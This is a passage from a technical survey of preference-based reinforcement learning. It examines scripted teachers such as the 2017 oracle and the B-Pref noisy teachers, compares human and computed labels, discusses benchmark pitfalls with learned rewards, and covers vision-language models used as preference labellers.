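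Their experiments do not show how much reward is at stake in practice. On eleven simulated robot tasks, they set the margin equal to the difference in the task's true rewards, so the two goals were the same. On the other two, they made the preferences circular. In one, a robot that walked high was preferred to a fast one, the fast one to a stable one, and the stable one to the high one.

*SP3O* also uses no reward model, but it keeps the goal of maximising expected reward. It was designed for tasks with chance, and presents this as an advantage over direct preference optimization (DPO) and P3O, which it describes as limited to single decisions or tasks without chance. For each pair of clips, it estimates the share of raters who prefer the first, uses the inverse logistic function to convert this share into a gap between the clips' scores, and then averages the gaps over pairs. The gap between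 the risky and safe actions is +1 when the risky action goes well and −20 when it goes badly. Averaging these gaps gives −1.1, the correct figure, whereas averaging the win rates first gave +0.65.

The conversion needs many answers to each question. Even the 50 simulated answers per pair in the robot experiments are too few to measure a gap of 20, because the smallest nonzero share possible is one in 50, which has log-odds of −3.9. If the learner recorded the loss as −3.9, the average would be 0.9 − 0.39 = +0.51, and the agent would gamble again.

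Some of the luck also remains in the segment's score, because *SP3O* counts the rewards the agent actually received before the segment's last step and, in the experiments, after it. The only chance in the simulated robot and text-generation tasks came from the starting conditions and the agent's own random choices, so these tasks did not test how the method handles lucky segments.

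## Scripted teachers that label segments by their true summed reward

A scripted teacher is a program that replaces a person and uses the task's true reward function to answer comparison queries. In its simplest form, it adds up the true rewards in each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. The learner receives only the answers. After training, the researchers score the learner's behaviour with the same reward function.

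Researchers use scripted teachers mainly to avoid the cost of human labels. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around such teachers. They ran each setting ten times, with up to 20,000 answers per run on the robot-arm tasks. At four seconds an answer, people would have needed about 220 hours to label ten runs of 20,000 answers for a single method. A scripted teacher answers immediately, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment exactly.

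Scripted teachers have therefore become the usual way to test new methods. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) note in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that when researchers do add an experiment with people, it is usually cursory and covers only their own method. Researchers still use scripted teachers in 2026, for example in the Meta-World experiments of Nabail and colleagues.

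### The oracle of 2017

Christiano and colleagues called their program a synthetic oracle. It picked whichever clip had collected more of the task's reward and labeled the clips equal when the totals matched. In every Atari game except Pong, they replaced the end of an episode with a penalty.

The researchers also adjusted the tasks so that the program and the human raters would base their labels on roughly the same things. They removed the penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from the reward in the standard robot tasks because viewers cannot see torques. On Atari, they blacked out the score, because a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. They also hid the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider.

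"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers computed from the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. The human answers worked about as well as 350 to 700 computed ones, depending on the task. Agents trained with 1,400 computed answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself.

On Atari, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as roughly 3,300 labels computed from the true reward, which is 40% fewer. The researchers suggested three possible reasons: people made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run disagreed, and labels came in at an uneven rate, which may have concentrated them on a narrow range of situations.

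With 3,300 labels computed from the true reward, the agent matched or nearly matched one trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert it got near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout it never caught up, though it improved a great deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

Qbert was among the tasks on which human and scripted teachers differed most. The agent trained on human answers got stuck, possibly because the short clips confused the raters. A program that reads the reward directly does not have this difficulty, so a test with computed answers would not have revealed the problem.

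On Ant and Enduro, people helped the agent more than the program did. Ant's true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' preference for upright robots was more useful. In Enduro, the raters rewarded a car for closing in on another, which the program could not do. The agent trained on their answers did about as well as one trained on the real score with DQN, another learning algorithm.

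The contractors were following a guide, though. For Hopper, they were to judge first by movement to the right and use height only to settle near-ties. For Breakout, the guide listed hitting the ball, breaking blocks and not losing the ball. These rules closely match the rewards the program summed. The broad agreement between people and the program is good evidence that people can apply such rules to short clips, but weaker evidence that they would have judged that way without the rules.

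### B-Pref and its imperfect teachers

Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic to test methods only with a perfect teacher. Their program can make several kinds of error, which five settings control. For each pair of clips, it works through these steps:

1. If both clips have a summed reward below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it answers "equal".
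3. Otherwise, it draws an answer at random, using the log-odds given below.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that answer.

For clips of H steps, the log-odds in step 3 are

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r^A_t - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r^B_t\right)$$

where $r^A_t$ and $r^B_t$ are the true rewards at step t of each clip. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the program picks the better clip. At β = 0 it answers at random, and as β grows without limit it stops making errors. The factor γ gives less weight to earlier steps, to imitate a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip. This is the reverse of an agent's discounting, which gives less weight to later steps.

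With β = 1 and γ = 1, the formula is exactly the partial-return model. Lee and colleagues defined a perfect teacher and five others that each differ from it in one setting. The last column of the table shows how each teacher would compare clip A, with rewards 0, 0 and 9, and clip B, with rewards 10, 0 and 0. The two thresholds in that column are illustrative.

| Teacher | Setting | Answer in the example |
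|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β unlimited, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | B |
| Stoc | β = 1 | B 73% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | B 90% of the time |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above 0 (here 12) | No answer |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above 0 (here 2) | Equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | A, because B's weighted sum is only 8.1 |

In the experiments, each threshold was a tenth of the current agent's average reward per clip, so it rose as the agent improved. If the agent earned 600 in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip was worth 30 on average and the threshold was 3. In the Myopic setting, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries less than 0.1%.

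The benchmark has four tasks. Two are walking tasks, one for a simulated two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot. The other two use a robot arm from Meta-World, which has to press a button in one task and sweep an object into a hole in the other. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method that uses a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. They divided each walking agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and measured the arm tasks by success rate.

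PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by a wide margin on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can pick the wrong segment.

Surprisingly, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle, the perfect teacher, on hard tasks such as the four-legged walk. Part of the reason may be that the Oracle's noiseless labels show only which segment has the larger sum, whereas an "equal" label shows that the gap is small.

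The choice of teacher can therefore change which conclusions a benchmark supports, and so can the choice of segment pairs to compare. On the four-legged walk, pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked better than random pairs, although more of them ended in ties. Pairs chosen to cover a wide range of situations did no better than random ones. In the 2017 tests, choosing pairs by disagreement gave mixed results.

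Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy for wrong labels on the two-legged walking task. They trained the reward model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, and gained little. They trace this technique to Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 paper describes softening the model's prediction instead of the label. When a label is wrong and the model confidently predicts the opposite, softening the prediction almost removes the gradient on each step's reward, while softening the label leaves 95% of it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the 2017 remedy works.

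### When the teacher and the learner share an assumption

The Stoc teacher sums the rewards in each clip and passes the difference through a logistic function. A learner that fits the partial-return model to these labels assumes exactly this, so the assumption is true by construction and the experiment cannot provide evidence against it. With the Oracle, the learner can match the teacher's answers arbitrarily closely by scaling up its rewards.

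The other four teachers depart from the learner's assumptions in ways that Lee and colleagues do not reveal to the learner, so they do test robustness. But each still starts from the summed true reward and then weighs it unevenly, withholds it, rounds it or misreports it. None accounts for where a clip starts or ends, or whether a good result came from luck.

In the corridor, every step has a reward of −1, so the walk towards the goal and the walk away from it have the same summed reward. Each of the six teachers therefore labels the pair a tie, gives no answer or picks at random. The partial-return model also predicts an even split, and its loss of 0.69 on that pair is the lowest any model could achieve.

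If people answered instead, about 73% would choose the walk towards the goal, going by the weights fitted to the delivery-task answers. A prediction of 50% would still have a loss of 0.69, but the best possible loss would be 0.58, so researchers could see that something was missing.

A scripted teacher also cannot show whether people give credit for luck. It always prefers the segment with the winning lottery ticket, as the model predicts, whereas people might judge the decision to buy the ticket.

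Some failures of the partial-return model do appear with scripted labels. An undetermined constant or a gamble of unknown size misleads the learner even if raters judge exactly as assumed, and Knox and colleagues found both problems using computed labels. Popular benchmarks don't expose these problems because of their tasks. In B-Pref, episodes have a fixed length, the physics involves no lotteries, and both clips in a pair are always equally long.

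Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons cannot distinguish between many reward functions, and they study one of these functions in place of the true one. This is mostly harmless on Meta-World, but in the corridor the substitute could be the reward of +1 per step that keeps the agent away from the goal.

A benchmark of this kind can also penalise a better model of people. Researchers who believe that raters judge by regret have to fit a regret model to sum-based answers, and Knox and colleagues found that this does more damage than fitting a sum-based model to regret-based answers. The sum-based learner would therefore probably rank higher however real people judge. Researchers who propose other models have the same advantage when they write their own teacher. For instance, the simulated rater in *SP3O* scores clips much as the method assumes.

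### Letting each model label its own data

The comparison is fairer if each model learns from labels it generated itself. Knox and colleagues did this on 100 random delivery maps, labelling the same pairs of segments by summed reward for one model and by regret for the other.

The regret model still achieved a higher average return, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level in 57% of the comparisons. The partial-return model therefore did worse even though it described the teacher correctly. A benchmark with sum-based labels cannot show this if it tests only sum-based learners.

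Knox and colleagues present the test as a measure of how well each model could do if people followed it perfectly, so it does not show that people judge by regret. It also favours regret in one respect, because a program that labels by regret has already solved the map, and its labels pass on the results of that planning.

With little extra work, a benchmark could include a teacher that accounts for end states. Lee and colleagues already train an agent on each task's true reward to normalise their scores, and such an agent learns to estimate the expected return from each state. A program could add this estimate for a clip's last state to the summed reward, perhaps with a smaller deduction for the first state, as the delivery-task answers suggest. Methods that do well with the Oracle but badly with this teacher would be relying on the partial-return assumption.

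### People and programs labelling the same behaviour

Metcalf and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of scripted and human labels. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run, using PEBBLE's approach with an extra training objective that helps the reward model represent how the robot moves. Each agent learned from 1,000 labels, collected in ten rounds of 100 from either a program or a crowd of people.

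For the crowd's labels, 50 people judged each pair and the majority answer was used. The 2,033 participants, from 46 countries, gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. Most projects cannot afford a procedure nearly this careful, and a majority of 50 should make fewer mistakes than the single contractor of the 2017 experiments.

The table gives the agents' average return during training as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The last round of labels came at step 190,000.

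| Training steps | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and computed labels worked almost equally well until the last round. After that, the agents trained on computed labels did better on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide an agent once its behaviour gets close to the target.

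Other results in the same study make that explanation less certain. Agreement among the 50 raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), rose from about 0.1 at the start to 0.45 at the end. If people found the late comparisons harder, one would expect them to agree less. By the last round, raters of the standing task agreed strongly on most pairs, although their agent fell furthest behind on that task.

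The raters may have been agreeing on something that the task's reward does not measure. The study scores every agent with the reward function that generated the computed labels, so it cannot rule this out. An agent that did what the raters wanted would lose points wherever they and the reward function differed. The robot that people taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times, so what the raters rewarded did not always match the name of the task.

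People did better than the program in the first round, when the robot's movements were mostly random. After one round of labels and 20,000 more steps of training, agents trained on human labels scored higher than agents trained on the program's labels on standing (0.66 to 0.54) and walking (0.87 to 0.69). The running scores were 1.01 and 0.96, but that difference probably means little, since even an agent trained on the true reward can hardly run by then.

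Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties, which people often gave in that round and the program never did. This fits B-Pref's finding that a teacher who admits ties can be more useful than a perfect one. Every tie from the crowd also counted as a mismatch with the program's label, which helps explain why the two matched on only 58% of pairs for running, 71% for standing and 75% for walking.

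More careful labels did not necessarily help. Agents trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for agents trained on 100 chosen at random. Agents trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement scored 0.44 and 0.49.

Metcalf and colleagues say their results justify using scripted labels to develop methods and test their parts. Before the last round, that seems fair for one method on three related tasks. But researchers mostly use these benchmarks to decide which of several methods is best, and a study of one method can't show whether human labels would produce the same ranking.

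Stored human labels make that test cheaper, because researchers can reuse them for any number of methods that learn from the same recorded behaviour. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) collected such labels for several standard tasks. In 2024, the Uni-RLHF project published a much larger set from crowdworkers and also trained methods on scripted labels. Reusing labels is harder with an agent that is still exploring, because its new behaviour needs new labels.

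Scripted labels could plausibly change how methods rank. In the *PrefMoE* experiments, which used crowdworkers' labels, most of the gain over a standard network came from letting a step's reward depend on earlier steps in the clip. Scripted labels computed from a reward that depends only on the current step contain no such dependence, so a benchmark that uses them would probably underrate this design.

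### What a known reward can catch

Scripted teachers are useful even if they don't resemble people. A researcher can raise a scripted teacher's error rate from 0 to 10% while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with human raters. The true reward also remains available as an independent check on what the agent has learned.

Tien, He and colleagues (2023) show why that check matters. They trained reward functions on 52,326 pairwise preferences for several simulated tasks. The learned rewards predicted unseen preferences very accurately, but agents trained on them earned far less true reward than agents trained on the true reward. The learned rewards also gave the worse agents higher scores. Someone with only the preferences and the learned reward would have concluded that training had gone well.

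A method that fails with perfect labels because of bugs or unstable training will probably fail with people's labels too. But a scripted teacher's labels can be no more helpful than the reward function used to compute them, so a method that fails with them may still work with people. In Enduro, the agent learned more from people's answers than from computed ones.

The final score can also be misleading when the agent learns only from recorded behaviour. Algorithms for this setting keep the agent close to what was recorded, because they have no evidence about anything else. If the recording mostly shows a robot walking well, an agent that stays close to it will walk well too, more or less regardless of its reward. In 2023, Anqi Li and colleagues reported that such algorithms could perform well when the rewards were zero everywhere, or even when the true rewards were reversed in sign.

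This undermines benchmarks for learned rewards in particular. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a trivial reward function was enough for good performance on many standard tasks with recorded data. They therefore evaluated their own method on selected tasks where copying the recorded behaviour would not have been enough, and where the learned preferences could enable an agent to perform new tasks that the recording did not explicitly show.

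If an agent can solve a task when trained on any reward, a high score on that task is not evidence for the partial-return model or any alternative to it. Researchers can test for this by training only one more agent, with a constant reward, and checking how far its score falls.

### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, offer a third source of labels. In 2024, RL-VLM-F gave such a model two images of a robot and a written description of the task, and used the model's choice between the images as the label. These labels do not depend on the true reward, so researchers can use that reward as an independent measure of the agent's performance while avoiding the cost of human raters.

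In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in this way on three Meta-World tasks. The model either chose between two images or ranked three to five. In the main experiments, it received four questions per round for 182 rounds in each training run, which took 728 requests when each question was a single choice between two images. The researchers ran each method five times and measured success by Meta-World's own criterion.

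When trained on single choices between two images, the agents opened a drawer in 89% of attempts, closed a door in 39% and pressed a button in 38%. A baseline called Oracle, presumably with access to the true reward, reached 86%, 100% and 88%. Ranking more images at once made no reliable difference. The best results using the model's answers were 54% on the door and 45% on the button, and the averages varied widely between runs.

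Each image shows a single moment, and the prompt asked the model to favour the one with more visible progress, such as a door closer to shut, so these labels are not based on summed reward. They reflect something closer to a state's value than its reward. In the corridor, the model would rank an image of cell 1 above one of cell 3, although a step from either cell earns −1. The fitted reward would rise towards the goal, so an agent maximising the sum of fitted rewards would go to the goal and stay there if the episode continued after it arrived. If the episode ended at the goal and the fitted rewards were positive, the agent would get a larger sum by waiting in cell 1.

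Katkuri and colleagues collected no human answers, so their experiments do not show whether the model's mistakes resemble those of people. The model was also sensitive to the camera view, so the researchers had to try several viewpoints and made the robot transparent to keep it from blocking the view. They also found that the models they tested struggled with grasping. They chose tasks in which success is easy to see, so the results are a poor guide to tasks in which success is hard to see. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in their preliminary tests.
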